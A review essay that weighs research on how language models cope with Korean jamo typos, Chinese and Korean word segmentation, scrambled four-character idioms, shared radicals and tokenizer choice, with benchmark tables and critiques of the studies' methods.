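A dropped final consonant always leaves a well-formed block, and a substitution often does. Repetition and transposition leave loose letters on the page.

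The artificial errors contain more loose letters than real typing would produce. A computer keyboard joins a consonant to the vowel that follows it, so the keystrokes ㄱ, ㅁ, ㅏ would normally appear as ㄱ마, not ㄱㅁㅏ. Pressing ㅅ twice in 나사 would usually give 낫사, where every block is well formed. The results for these two kinds of error are therefore a rough guide to the effect of real typing errors.

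### The effect on exam scores

Lee and Lee put the errors into all 35,030 questions of KMMLU, the Korean multiple-choice exam, and left the answer choices unchanged. They made five versions for each kind of error, affecting 5% to 25% of the blocks in a question, or of the spaces when the error was missing spaces. No question contained more than one kind of error.

They tested SK Telecom's A.X 3.1 Light, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and two sizes of LG's EXAONE 3.5, all without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives each model's accuracy on the clean exam and the average number of points it lost across the five versions.

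| Model | Clean exam | Substitution | Dropped final | Repetition | Transposition | Missing space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 41.9% | −2.8 | −3.0 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −0.2 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 47.2% | −3.5 | −3.9 | −1.9 | −5.8 | −0.3 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5% | −3.3 | −3.9 | −1.0 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5% | −3.7 | −4.2 | −1.3 | −4.1 | −0.1 |

The losses were larger than these averages in the worst versions. With a quarter of the blocks affected, EXAONE 7.8B lost up to 10.0 points. Guessing gives a score of 25% on this exam, so the model lost almost half of its lead over guessing.

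Lee and Lee conclude that larger models are no more robust, partly because EXAONE 7.8B's score fell more than the 2.4B version's. But the larger model also started with a bigger lead over guessing. As a share of that lead, the two models' losses from substitution and dropped final consonants are nearly the same, and the larger model is clearly worse only on transposition. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, also lost more from errors inside syllable blocks than from missing spaces.

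Missing spaces did almost no harm. Lee and Lee suggest that tokenizers partly recover word boundaries. Another possible reason is that models were trained on plenty of Korean without proper spaces, since missing spaces are the most common error in the real data.

It is unclear whether typing errors reduce accuracy more in Korean than in English. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated keyboard slips in twelve languages, including English but not Korean. They also found that accuracy fell as errors increased, even in larger models. But they counted errors per word and used different exams, so their drops in accuracy can't be compared with the Korean ones.

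### What a misplaced letter does to the tokens

There is good reason to expect more trouble in Korean than in English. If someone types *clod* instead of *cold*, the text still has the same four letters and bytes, though the tokenizer may split them differently.

The code for a Korean syllable block is unrelated to the codes for the same letters written separately. The block 감 is EA B0 90 in UTF-8, while the loose letters ㄱㅁㅏ are E3 84 B1, E3 85 81 and E3 85 8F. Separating the letters therefore turns three bytes into nine, none of which appears in the block's code. A tokenizer with a single token for 감 needs at least three tokens for the loose letters if it has no token that combines them, and as many as nine if it has to encode every byte separately. The rewriting step in Qwen3's tokenizer doesn't help, because it only joins letters that Unicode encodes as joining letters, which are different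 characters from these.

Lee and Lee did not publish token counts, but the bytes show how the other errors differ:

- Substituting a vowel to turn 감 into 검 changes two of the three bytes.
- Dropping the final consonant to get 가 changes only the last byte.
- Repeating a letter in 나ㅅ사 adds three bytes and prevents the tokenizer from using a single token for 나사.
- Removing a space leaves every block intact, although the next word may get a different token.

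The exam results don't follow this order. Dropping a final consonant changes one byte and lowered the four models' average score by 3.8 points, while repetition adds three bytes and lowered it by 1.4. Transposition, which breaks up the whole block, lowered it by 4.2, hardly more than dropping a consonant did.

The lost information probably matters as much as the broken tokens. Repetition leaves the original block readable, but a dropped consonant can turn one real word into another. In one exam question, 설명 ("explanation") became 서명 ("signature"), with no obvious sign of an error for a model to detect.

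### Correction, warnings and reasoning

Lee and Lee tried correcting the spelling with KoGEC, an existing Korean correction program, before giving the questions to the models. Accuracy on questions with substituted letters fell for all four models. KoGEC repaired some questions with stray letters but left 서명 unchanged. In a badly damaged question about "accounting information", it dropped the word for "accounting", which produced a fluent question about something else.

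Warning the models that a question might contain typing errors made little difference on KMMLU. Step-by-step reasoning helped, but it takes much more text and so costs more. Lee and Lee looked for a way to use it only on questions with errors.

TACoT (Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought) uses a simple classifier trained on the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a question. The training used 176 general-knowledge questions with and without errors. If the classifier detects a likely error, the model reasons before answering; otherwise, the model answers directly.

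The classifier works well even on kinds of error absent from its training. Given a clean question and one with errors, it rates the one with errors as more suspicious about 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. The internal change caused by typing errors differs from the change between questions the model gets right and wrong, so the classifier is not merely detecting hard questions. But a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying the wrong letter.

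A.X 3.1 Light gained the most from the method:

| A.X 3.1 Light | Clean | Substitution | Dropped final | Repetition | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.5% | 46.2% | 45.6% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| KoGEC first | 49.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 47.9% | 44.0% |
| Warning | 50.8% | 46.9% | 46.0% | 49.3% | 47.0% |
| Reasoning every time | 57.1% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 54.9% | 52.1% |
| TACoT | 49.6% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 52.8% | 51.0% |

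TACoT raised the four models' accuracy on questions with jamo errors by 0.2 to 4.8 points. It produced about 37% less text than having the models reason every time.

Most of this gain comes from reasoning in general rather than from repairing the damaged text. When A.X reasoned on every question, its score rose by 7.6 points on clean questions and about 6 on damaged ones. With TACoT, all four models scored higher on questions with repeated letters than on clean questions, because the damaged questions triggered reasoning and the clean ones usually didn't.

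A stricter test does show some repair. Lee and Lee took the 7,311 questions that all four models had answered correctly when the text had no errors, and compared TACoT with a method that randomly chose the same number of questions for reasoning. TACoT's advantage was close to zero when errors were few and grew to between 0.8 and 2.3 points when they were most frequent.

In its written reasoning, Qwen3 4B repaired a question that began 컴퓨터 ㅏㄱ. It changed the opening to 컴퓨터가 ("a computer", as the subject) and restored the other broken blocks. It then chose the right answer, which it had missed when answering directly.

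TACoT needs access to a model's internal numbers, so people who use a company's model over the internet can't add it. Other researchers change the model's input instead. *SCRIPT* (2026), for example, adds information about jamo to Korean models.

### Spelling that people disguise on purpose

Koreans sometimes misspell words deliberately so that other Koreans can read them but software can't. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 한국인 여러분 ("dear Koreans") written as 헌쿡인 열어분, which sounds similar when read aloud. Other misspellings rely on appearance, such as 댕댕이 for 멍멍이 ("doggy"), which works because 댕 and 멍 look alike.

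Lee and colleagues collected such tricks from online reviews, turned them into rules and applied them to ordinary sentences. They then asked models to restore the originals and scored the results with chrF, which measures shared character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 41.8, or 52.6 with five examples. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 8 and 15, and between 34 and 40 after training on the task. Native speakers scored 82.1.

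Jamo explain only part of this large gap, because each sentence combined two to four kinds of disguise, some of which reorder whole syllable blocks, switch to Latin letters or add emoji. The models also did worse on 144 real reviews than on the artificial sentences, even after training.

Disguised spelling makes it harder for websites to filter abusive comments. Lee and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier on ordinary Korean comments, and it scored 95.1 out of 100 on similar comments but 53.7 on disguised ones. Training it on disguised comments raised that score to 89.6 without lowering its score on ordinary comments.

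Korean slang also forms new words by changing spellings and combining syllables. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models, including current ones, on recent Korean words. For words older than its training cutoff, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right word to fill a gap in a sentence 97.8% of the time, but identified how the word had formed only 79.5% of the time. Qwen3.5 9B scored 81.5% and 28.6%. Many of these words combine whole syllables, such as 갑분싸 ("sudden awkward silence"), which takes one block from each of three words, so the test is better evidence about word formation than about jamo.

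## Words, spaces and character order

The same instruction to edit "a word" means a different task in English, Chinese and Korean because, of the three, only English consistently separates single words with spaces.

### Chinese words

The string 乒乓球拍卖 can be split into 乒乓球 and 拍卖, "auctioning ping-pong balls", or into 乒乓球拍 and 卖, "selling ping-pong bats", and only the context shows which is meant. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *Segment First or Comprehend First?* that language models can use this context. The models chose the auction in a sentence about a charity gala and the bats in a sentence about a shop.

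A phrase with only one sensible reading can still contain accidental words. *Word Segmentation for Asian Languages* (2024) gives the example 部分居民生活水平 ("the living standard of some residents"), which splits into 部分 ("some"), 居民 ("residents"), 生活 ("living") and 水平 ("standard"). By chance, 分居 ("separation") and 民生 ("people's livelihood") also appear across the boundaries between them.

Readers also disagree about where words end. For *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese* (1994), Sproat, Shih and colleagues asked six native speakers, three from Taiwan and three from mainland China, to mark every place in 100 sentences where they might pause when reading aloud. The speakers' average agreement was 0.76, where 1 would mean identical divisions. The researchers' program agreed with the speakers almost as well, at 0.75. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions,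 since people don't pause after every word.

Current programs split Chinese differently because they follow different conventions. *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (2025) contrasts LTP, which keeps compounds together, with stanza, which by default splits Chinese into smaller meaningful parts, but neither convention is wrong.

Language models come fairly close to expert divisions when they only have to find the words in a text. Zhang, He and colleagues tested models on four hand-segmented Chinese collections. GPT-4 had F-scores of 75.0 to 80.6 out of 100, and Qwen1.5 7B, a much smaller Chinese model, had 78.4 to 86.7. They think inconsistent standards for dividing words may limit the scores.

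### Korean spaced words

Korean spaces prevent many ambiguities. Without them, 아버지가방에들어가신다 can mean "Father enters the room" or "Father enters the bag". The syllable 가 can mark 아버지 ("father") as the subject, or it can be the start of 가방 ("bag"). A space before or after 가 shows which meaning is intended.

Linguists call the text between two spaces in Korean an eojeol. According to *Constituency Structure over Eojeol in Korean Treebanks* (2025), it typically consists of a stem and one or more grammatical elements, such as particles and endings. For example, 쇼핑하자 ("let's go shopping") contains 쇼핑 ("shopping"), 하 ("do") and 자 ("let's"). Collections of Korean text differ in how they treat punctuation. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) notes that the Penn Korean Treebank separates it from words, as English collections do, while parts of the Sejong corpus leave quotation marks attached.

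GPT-4 scored only 44.9 when Zhang, He and colleagues had it divide Korean text into words. One possible reason is that it is unclear what counts as a word in Korean. Splitting 아버지가 into "father" and its particle is reasonable, but a model that does so loses points if the reference answer keeps them together.

### When tokens cross word boundaries

Byte-pair encoding merges sequences that often appear next to each other, without regard to words or their parts. In an example from Park and colleagues, a tokenizer splits 쇼핑하자 ("let's shop") into 쇼, 핑하 and 자. The middle token combines the second half of "shopping" with "do". To replace "shopping" with another activity, a model has to change a token that also contains "do".

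In Korean, tokens that cross a boundary between meaningful parts are more common with larger vocabularies. Park and colleagues found that such tokens made up 6.6% of the total with a vocabulary of 4,000 entries and 37.2% with 64,000. They also tried splitting the text into meaningful parts before applying byte-pair encoding. With 32,000 entries, this raised Korean-to-English translation quality from 38.7 to 40.3 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. The extra step also produced about 70% more tokens per sentence, so the better boundaries may not explain the whole gain. Ordinary byte-pair encoding did better on a reading comprehension test.

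Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured the same mismatch in Chinese. They split 1,000 Wikipedia entries into words with jieba, a popular dictionary-based program, and ran seven tokenizers on the text. Between 14% and 25% of the word boundaries fell inside a token. For example, Qwen3's tokenizer has a single token for 是一个 ("is a"), which is two words, 是 and 一个.

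A model can go wrong when it has to continue from the middle of such a token. Xu and colleagues told models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. When the supplied text ended in 它是 ("it is"), Qwen3-32B left out 一个 and continued with the next word. It continued correctly in 15.4% of 2,304 cases of this kind, compared with 93.9% when the supplied text stopped at the previous token boundary (here, after 它).

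The likely reason is that the tokenizer always merges 是 and 一个, so the model almost never saw them as separate tokens in training. Larger models did no better. But a sampling method that also considers tokens extending past the end of the supplied text raised accuracy to 100%, so the model had not misunderstood the sentence. Chatbot users rarely meet this problem because special markers separate their message from the answer.

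A tokenizer would respect more word boundaries if a program marked the likely ones before merging began. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of finding them. One looks for groups of characters that occur together far more often than chance would predict and that appear next to many different characters. The other inserts a boundary where the next character is hard for a small language model to predict. On about 90,000 characters of news text, both methods produced tokens that matched hand-marked words better than those from ordinary byte-pair encoding. This doesn't by itself show that a model using these tokens would edit words better.

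### Editing words in *EXECUTE*

The word tasks in *EXECUTE* show a large gap between languages with and without spaces. Qwen 2.5 32B edited words well in English and fairly well in Korean, but badly in Chinese and Japanese, which also has no spaces between words:

| Edit | English | Korean | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | 97.6% | 92.5% | 53.4% | 65.9% |
| Delete a word | 95.7% | 91.0% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
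| Replace a word | 99.0% | 90.5% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| Swap two words | 92.4% | 79.3% | 43.9% | 29.4% |

The model correctly swapped two characters within a Chinese word 92.0% of the time, so its difficulty in Chinese isn't with editing in general. It can also usually find the word, since it was right 98.1% of the time when asked whether a Chinese sentence contains a given word.

Having to edit several tokens instead of one probably doesn't explain why word edits are harder in Chinese and Japanese, although Edman and colleagues suggest it may. In their own statistics, the average Chinese word in the stories takes 1.25 tokens, slightly fewer than the average English word (1.32). Korean words average 2.71 tokens, yet the model scored 24 to 39 points higher in Korean than in Chinese.

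Tokens that contain more than one word are a more plausible obstacle. To insert something between 是 and 一个, a model has to replace the common token 是一个 with two tokens that rarely appear together in its training data. But this probably explains only part of the gap. Xu and colleagues found that a fifth of the word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fall inside one of Qwen3's tokens. If Qwen 2.5 failed at every such boundary and did as well as in English everywhere else, it would insert words correctly about 78% of the time, well above the actual 53.4%. This is a rough estimate, because the proportion may be different in children's stories.

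The lack of spaces between words fits the scores better. Six of the eight languages in *EXECUTE* have spaces between words, and Qwen 2.5 32B scored at least 79% on every word edit in all six. It never scored above 70% on a word edit in Chinese or Japanese, the two languages without spaces. Spaces don't guarantee high scores, though, since Llama 3.3 70B scored below 50% on every word edit in Hindi, which has them.

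Missing spaces could make a task unclear. Suppose a model is told to delete the word 他 ("he") from a sentence that also contains 他们 ("they"). In English, spaces show that the *the* in *they* is not the word *the*. If the Chinese sentence has no spaces, the model has to infer that the 他 in 他们 is part of a different word and should stay.

The reference answers may also be wrong or debatable, because Edman and colleagues used a program, jieba, to divide the Chinese stories into words. Zhang, He and colleagues warn that such programs might split 武汉市长 ("the mayor of Wuhan") into 武汉市 ("Wuhan City") and 长 ("long"). If the task were to delete 长, the expected answer would cut the word for "mayor" in half, and a model that sensibly left the word intact would be marked wrong. Even where the program makes no clear error, a competent reader could place some word boundaries differently.

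*EXECUTE*'s scores don't distinguish between three possible causes of error. The model may fail to find a word's boundaries, place them differently from jieba, or find them correctly but make a mistake in the edit. Testing it on the same Chinese sentences with spaces between the words would help distinguish these causes. If the scores rose to the Korean level, segmentation would be the main problem.

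### Putting characters back in order

*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents OrderProbe, a test that involves almost no segmentation. The model is given a fixed four-character expression with its characters in the wrong order and has to restore the original. For example, 添足画蛇 should become 画蛇添足, "draw a snake and add feet", which means to spoil something by adding too much.

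Fixed expressions make the answers easy to check because they normally have one valid order, while a scrambled sentence may have several. Five native speakers of each language helped to remove expressions with competing forms, which left a total of 3,543 in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The four characters in each expression have 24 possible orders, 23 of them wrong, so the full test has 81,489 inputs.

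Kang and colleagues tested twelve models between October 2025 and January 2026, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With no worked examples and no step-by-step reasoning, the models restored 21.0% of the expressions on average. The best, Qwen3 14B, restored 31.1%. Native or highly proficient speakers did much better on a sample of the same inputs:

| Script | Average of twelve models | Best model | People |
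|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 25.2% | 37.6% | 88.6% |
| Traditional Chinese | 20.3% | 30.2% | 84.1% |
| Japanese | 19.7% | 30.4% | 72.8% |
| Korean | 5.7% | 11.6% | 46.5% |

Picking one of the 23 other orders at random would succeed 4.3% of the time, so the models' Korean average is barely better than guessing.

Kang and colleagues attribute the low Korean scores to the fact that a single syllable block conveys little meaning. A Chinese character keeps its meaning when the characters are reordered, so a reader who sees 蛇 ("snake") and 足 ("foot") has a good clue. The Korean examples in the prompts are Chinese idioms in Korean spelling, such as 화사첨족 for 画蛇添足. In this idiom 사 stands for "snake", but it is also the Korean reading of the characters for "four" and "death". People also found Korean hardest, which supports this explanation.

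Broken tokens seem to matter less. Qwen3 14B used an average of 4.31 tokens for a Korean expression of four blocks, so it seldom split a block into fragments. It still restored only 11.6% of the Korean expressions, compared with 37.6% of the simplified Chinese ones. Llama 3 8B used 6.84 tokens and restored 2.0%, but it was also one of the weakest models in Chinese.

The instructions probably made all these scores too low. Kang and colleagues write that models had to give both the restored expression and its meaning, but in the basic prompt they print, they request only the meaning and don't mention that the characters are out of order. When they requested only the restored expression for 200 inputs, the success rate was 43.5%. This figure is fairer to compare with the human scores, because people had to restore the expression but didn't have to explain it.

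Unclear instructions also make it hard to tell how much reasoning helps. With step-by-step reasoning, the average rose to 31.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 20.1% to 62.2%. But the reasoning prompt also included an instruction to check whether the characters were in the wrong order. Three worked examples, which showed the models what to do, raised the average to 36.8%.

### How much is memory?

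A model that has often seen 画蛇添足 may recognise it from its four characters without working out their order. Memory helps with common expressions. In simplified Chinese, models restored 36.8% of the most common ones and 14.7% of the rarest. In Korean, the figures were 10.8% and 2.4%.

Kang and colleagues also invented four-character expressions that appear in no dictionary of idioms. Models put 16.8% of these in the intended order, compared with 30.4% of real expressions. The score for invented expressions is little more than half the score for real ones, though the researchers describe the difference as slight. Still, 16.8% is almost four times what guessing would achieve, so models can sometimes work out an order from meaning. Their true ability may be somewhat higher, because an invented expression has no established order and another order might make equal sense.

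Knowing an expression is not enough to restore it, however. Kang and colleagues picked out the cases in which a model had correctly explained an expression in its normal order. They then sorted the scrambled versions by how many neighbouring pairs of characters were still together:

| Pairs still together | Model had explained the expression well | Model had explained it badly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 4.8% |
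| One | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| Two | 40.2% | 13.1% |

The scrambled 添足画蛇 belongs in the last row because 添足 and 画蛇 are intact. The models' memory of an expression thus seems to depend partly on the order of its characters. An intact pair may also preserve a token from the original, but the experiment doesn't test this.

When models fail, they often read the characters literally. The idiom 倾国倾城, "topple states and cities", describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. Given the characters in the order 城倾国倾, Qwen3 8B explained that a country and its cities had fallen to an enemy. Kang and colleagues estimate that 31.5% of all answers were literal readings like this.

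## How much of the failure the tokenizer explains

Tokenizer blindness, the hypothesis that models fail at character-level and sub-character tasks because tokens hide the form of the text, can be read in two ways. On a strong reading, a model can't know how a token is written, since it receives only the token's number. That is false, because models spell common English words almost perfectly. On a weaker reading, a model has to learn the form of each token indirectly, from other text, and fails where that text doesn't teach it enough. Several predictions follow:

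- Letters or characters inside a long token should be harder to locate than those with tokens of their own.
- Models should do better on characters whose tokens give away part of their form.
- Changing only the tokenizer should change the results.
- Cutting text into smaller units should remove most of the failures.

### Other possible causes

Models may also fail because their training data contained less Chinese and Korean than English. This would fit the results on *TASE*, where six models from Chinese companies did better in Chinese than in English.

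The rarity of written descriptions of characters' shapes may matter more than the tokenizer. Tokens hide pronunciation as completely as they hide shape. The token for 花 contains neither the syllable *huā* nor the parts 艹 and 化. If tokens were the whole problem, GPT-4o should have been about as bad at sounds as at shapes. It gave the correct pinyin for every common character in *Phun-Bench* but scored only 52.4% at splitting and joining characters on *TASE*, even though that average includes easier English questions.

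Models may also fail because they are trained to continue text in likely ways, while editing tasks require unlikely strings such as *thebreb*. Edman and colleagues observed that models tend to produce real words and grammatical sentences even when the task requires something else. A model could therefore be able to identify every letter of a word and still write the wrong answer.

### Shared tokens and shared radicals

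Haslett used the link between first tokens and radicals to test whether tokens mislead models about Chinese characters. Characters with the same first token share a radical 70% of the time in GPT-4's tokenizer, 94% in GPT-4o's and 92% in Llama 3's, compared with about 2% for random pairs. The figure is lower for GPT-4 because more of its tokenizer's first tokens are single bytes, and characters with the same first byte share a radical 11% of the time.

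The first experiment asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether two characters contain the same radical. Each test character appeared in four pairs. For GPT-4o, one set paired 骆 ("camel"), whose radical is 马 ("horse"), with:

- 骐 ("spotted horse"), which has the same radical and the same first token
- 骶 ("tailbone"), which has the same first token but a different radical
- 驸 ("extra horse"), which has the same radical but a different first token
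- 隼 ("falcon"), which has neither in common with 骆.

There were 5,144 pairs for GPT-4, but only 816 for Llama 3 and 520 for GPT-4o, whose tokenizers leave more characters whole.

In a second experiment, the models rated how similar the two characters were in meaning, from 1 to 5. In a third, they chose the odd one out of five characters. Four of the five always shared a radical and a first token, and the fifth varied in the same four ways as above. The table shows how much sharing a first token or a radical changed the probability of answering "yes", the similarity rating, and the probability of choosing the fifth character.

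| Experiment | What the characters share | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same radical? | first token | +22.4 points | +54.2 points | +43.4 points |
| Same radical? | radical | +56.8 points | +36.5 points | +18.7 points |
| Similarity rating | first token | +0.59 | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| Similarity rating | radical | +0.59 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Odd one out | first token | −29.4 points | −45.5 points | −42.5 points |
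| Odd one out | radical | −44.8 points | −21.8 points | −23.9 points |

These estimates separate the two effects from each other and from real similarity of meaning, which Haslett measured with an older program that doesn't divide characters. The estimate of +0.59 for a shared radical in GPT-4 is probably a copying error, because the test statistic printed beside it fits a value of just over 0.2.

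All three models showed some knowledge of radicals, but shared tokens led to wrong answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were more likely to answer that two characters share a radical when the pair shared only a token, like 骆 and 骶, than when it shared a radical, like 骆 and 驸. This doesn't show that shared tokens affect these two models more than they affect GPT-4, because the two were tested on rarer characters.

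Sharing a token raised Llama 3's similarity ratings for characters by about as much as sharing a radical did. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because the question didn't mention the characters' form. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary use, where the surrounding sentence helps determine a character's meaning, but the experiments used only isolated characters.

Haslett found the same kind of error with word endings in twelve European languages. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts *fermenting* just before *ing*, but *whimpering* before *pering*. When four words ended in the same token and a fifth had the same suffix but a different last token, GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the fifth as the odd one out 34% of the time and Llama 3 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. All three models showed the effect in English, so having plenty of training text doesn't remove it.

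### One token or three

An obvious remedy for misleading fragments is to give every character its own token. Haslett tested this by comparing single-token characters with characters that the tokenizer splits into three single bytes. The first two rows of the table show how likely the models were to recognise that two characters share a radical. The last two show how likely they were to pick out, from five characters, the one with a different radical.

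| Task and model | Three tokens per character | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Same radical, GPT-4 | 98.6% | 21.9% |
| Same radical, GPT-4o | 99.9% | 43.2% |
| Odd one out, GPT-4 | 98.7% | 40.9% |
| Odd one out, GPT-4o | 99.8% | 58.9% |

Models did far worse on characters with their own token than on characters split into fragments. This is despite having had more chances to learn about the first group, which is much more common in ordinary text. The likely reason is that the fragments revealed the answer. 时 ("time") and 星 ("star") both contain 日 ("sun"), and in UTF-8 both begin with the byte E6, so they can share a fragment when split. If each has its own token, the model receives two unrelated numbers and has to have learned that both characters contain 日.

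Giving every character its own token therefore removes the only information in the input about the character's form. It is still a good choice for tasks such as swapping or deleting whole characters.

However, the comparison makes fragments look more useful than they are. Nearly all pairs of three-token characters that shared a radical also shared their first byte. A model that had learned nothing about radicals could have got almost all of those pairs right by answering "yes" whenever the first tokens matched. The same rule would usually fail on other characters, since most that share a first byte have different radicals. Haslett accepts that shared bytes may explain the advantage, but argues that this is why bytes are valuable. That seems right, but it means the high scores don't show that models learned more about the characters.

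GPT-4o's results for three-token characters also come from very small samples, with 17 pairs sharing a radical in the first task and nine groups with an odd one out in the second. The comparison couldn't include Llama 3 because its tokenizer splits only three of the 4,895 listed characters into single bytes.

Fragments don't seem to help models list a character's components either. In the tests by Edman and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B, whose tokenizer rarely splits a Chinese character, listed components much better than Llama 3.3 70B, whose tokenizer splits many more. The two models also differ in their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

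### English in Amharic letters

*EXECUTE* found that Llama 3.3 70B averaged 96.4% in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, and only 75.2% in English, even though its training text contains little Amharic and tokenizers cut most Amharic characters into bytes. The model did almost as well in Tamazight (95.6%) and Santali (95.2%), whose scripts it had probably hardly encountered.

Edman and colleagues suspected that the model did well because it had learned these languages poorly and had no ingrained patterns to overcome. To test this, they made two altered versions of the English text. One used a cipher to replace every Latin letter with an Amharic one. The other kept the letters but made each a separate one-byte token. The table averages the scores for the four letter edits (insert, delete, replace and swap) and the matching word edits.

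| Text given to Llama 3.3 70B | Letter edits | Word edits | All twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 36.3% | 95.6% | 75.2% |
| English, one token per letter | 47.6% | 4.4% | 39.4% |
| English in Amharic letters | 97.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Amharic | 96.4% | 96.0% | 96.4% |

The model did almost everything correctly with ciphered English. Its score for inserting a letter rose from 13.5% to 98.6%. It could clearly follow the instructions and edit text one character at a time.

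Separating the letters without disguising the words helped much less. Accuracy on letter edits reached only 47.6%, when it should have risen close to 98% if long tokens were the only obstacle. The overall average of 39.4% is misleading, because it fell below that of ordinary English mainly because scores on the word tasks collapsed. Edman and colleagues explain that the model rarely encounters English as single letters. It produced random capitals, extra spaces and endless repetition, and they expect that some further training would greatly improve its scores.

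The experiment is good evidence that habit matters, but it can't show how much. The cipher hides familiar words and also breaks up the long tokens, and both changes could contribute to the result. The version with one token per letter was meant to separate their effects, but its strange output makes it a poor comparison. A better test would disguise the words but keep the tokens long, for example by consistently replacing each English token with an unrelated one of the same length.

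Edman and colleagues' conclusion that models do better on *EXECUTE* in languages they know less well is too general. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41.9% in Amharic and 62.1% in English, and the 32B version also did slightly worse in Amharic than in English. Llama 3.3 scored only 56.4% in Hindi, although it must have seen far less Hindi than English.

The Amharic result also doesn't apply to the parts of Chinese characters. A model can delete a letter from a ciphered word using only the prompt, but it needs information from its training to list the parts of 晚, so less training on Chinese wouldn't help.

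### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Published models differ in training text and size as well as tokenizer. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models with tokenizers taken from existing models. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting its token table. All fourteen had the same design, starting values and mix of training text, which was 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

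They then asked simple multiple-choice questions, such as how many legs a cow has, and repeated them with the text altered. The table shows what share of its accuracy each model lost on Chinese questions. ByT5's tokenizer uses single bytes, and BLOOM's comes from a multilingual model.

| Tokenizer | Tokens per Chinese word | Traditional characters | Pinyin without tones | Keyboard errors | Scanning errors |
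|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 5.00 | 18% | 46% | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-2 | 3.54 | 11% | 67% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.49 | 9% | 66% | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 1.44 | 3% | 67% | 23% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 | 1.21 | 18% | 64% | 11% | 25% |
| BLOOM | 1.16 | 10% | 48% | 11% | 11% |

The tokenizer alone can make a large difference. When questions contained errors like those made by text-scanning software, the model with GPT-4o's tokenizer lost 40% of its accuracy and the model with BLOOM's lost 11%. But splitting text into smaller pieces doesn't reliably help. ByT5's tokenizer splits Chinese into the smallest pieces of any in the table and BLOOM's into the largest, yet the two models lost about the same share of their accuracy on most of these changes to the questions. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between how efficiently a tokenizer encodes text and how well its model handled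 the altered questions.

Small differences in the table mean little. The Chinese part has 485 questions covering 18 kinds of change, or about 27 for each, so one answer changes the score for a kind by almost four percentage points.

The pattern held in four models trained on equal amounts of text. This test was needed because the original models had all trained on about 100 billion tokens, which was 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 477 for the tokenizer that packs text most tightly. Model size also mattered little. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on average.

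*TokSuite* tests whether a model can still answer simple questions, such as how many legs a cow has, when the text looks unusual. It doesn't include Korean or questions about character components. The ability it tests is related to knowledge of how characters are built, but a model can do well on it much more easily without that knowledge than it could on questions about components.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, retested the same fourteen models on ordinary benchmarks. Within a language, the best and worst models differed by 4.5 points on average. The researchers also tested other groups of models, 159 in all, and found that none of 29 tokenizer measures reliably predicted performance, so a developer can't yet choose the best tokenizer from its statistics.

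They also found that scores on spelling tasks were only weakly correlated with general performance. But when *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling information to the values that a model looks up for each token, models with 40 to 800 million parameters improved on standard benchmarks as well as spelling tasks. Without this help, a model has to learn a word's spelling many times over, because capital letters, spaces and typing errors all produce different tokens.

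### Long tokens in English

Counting and locating letters seem to depend on tokens in different ways. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested seven models on English strings of 4 to 10 letters. On average, the models counted a letter's occurrences correctly 77.3% of the time, but correctly gave the position of its first occurrence only 43.6% of the time and of its last only 32.4%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 89.5%, 64.7% and 63.1% on the same three tasks.

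The number of tokens in a word was almost uncorrelated with counting accuracy (−0.05 on average). Accuracy was more strongly related to the number of times the letter occurred, with models doing worse when there were more occurrences (−0.31). For locating a letter, the length of the token containing it was a better predictor. For GPT-4o, the correlation was −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last. A correlation of this size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether an answer was right, so long tokens are one of several obstacles.

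The counting result may understate how much counting depends on tokens. In the 2025 preprint, Uzan and Pinter suggest that developers may have trained their models specifically to count letters after many people online mocked the models for miscounting the *r*s in *strawberry*.

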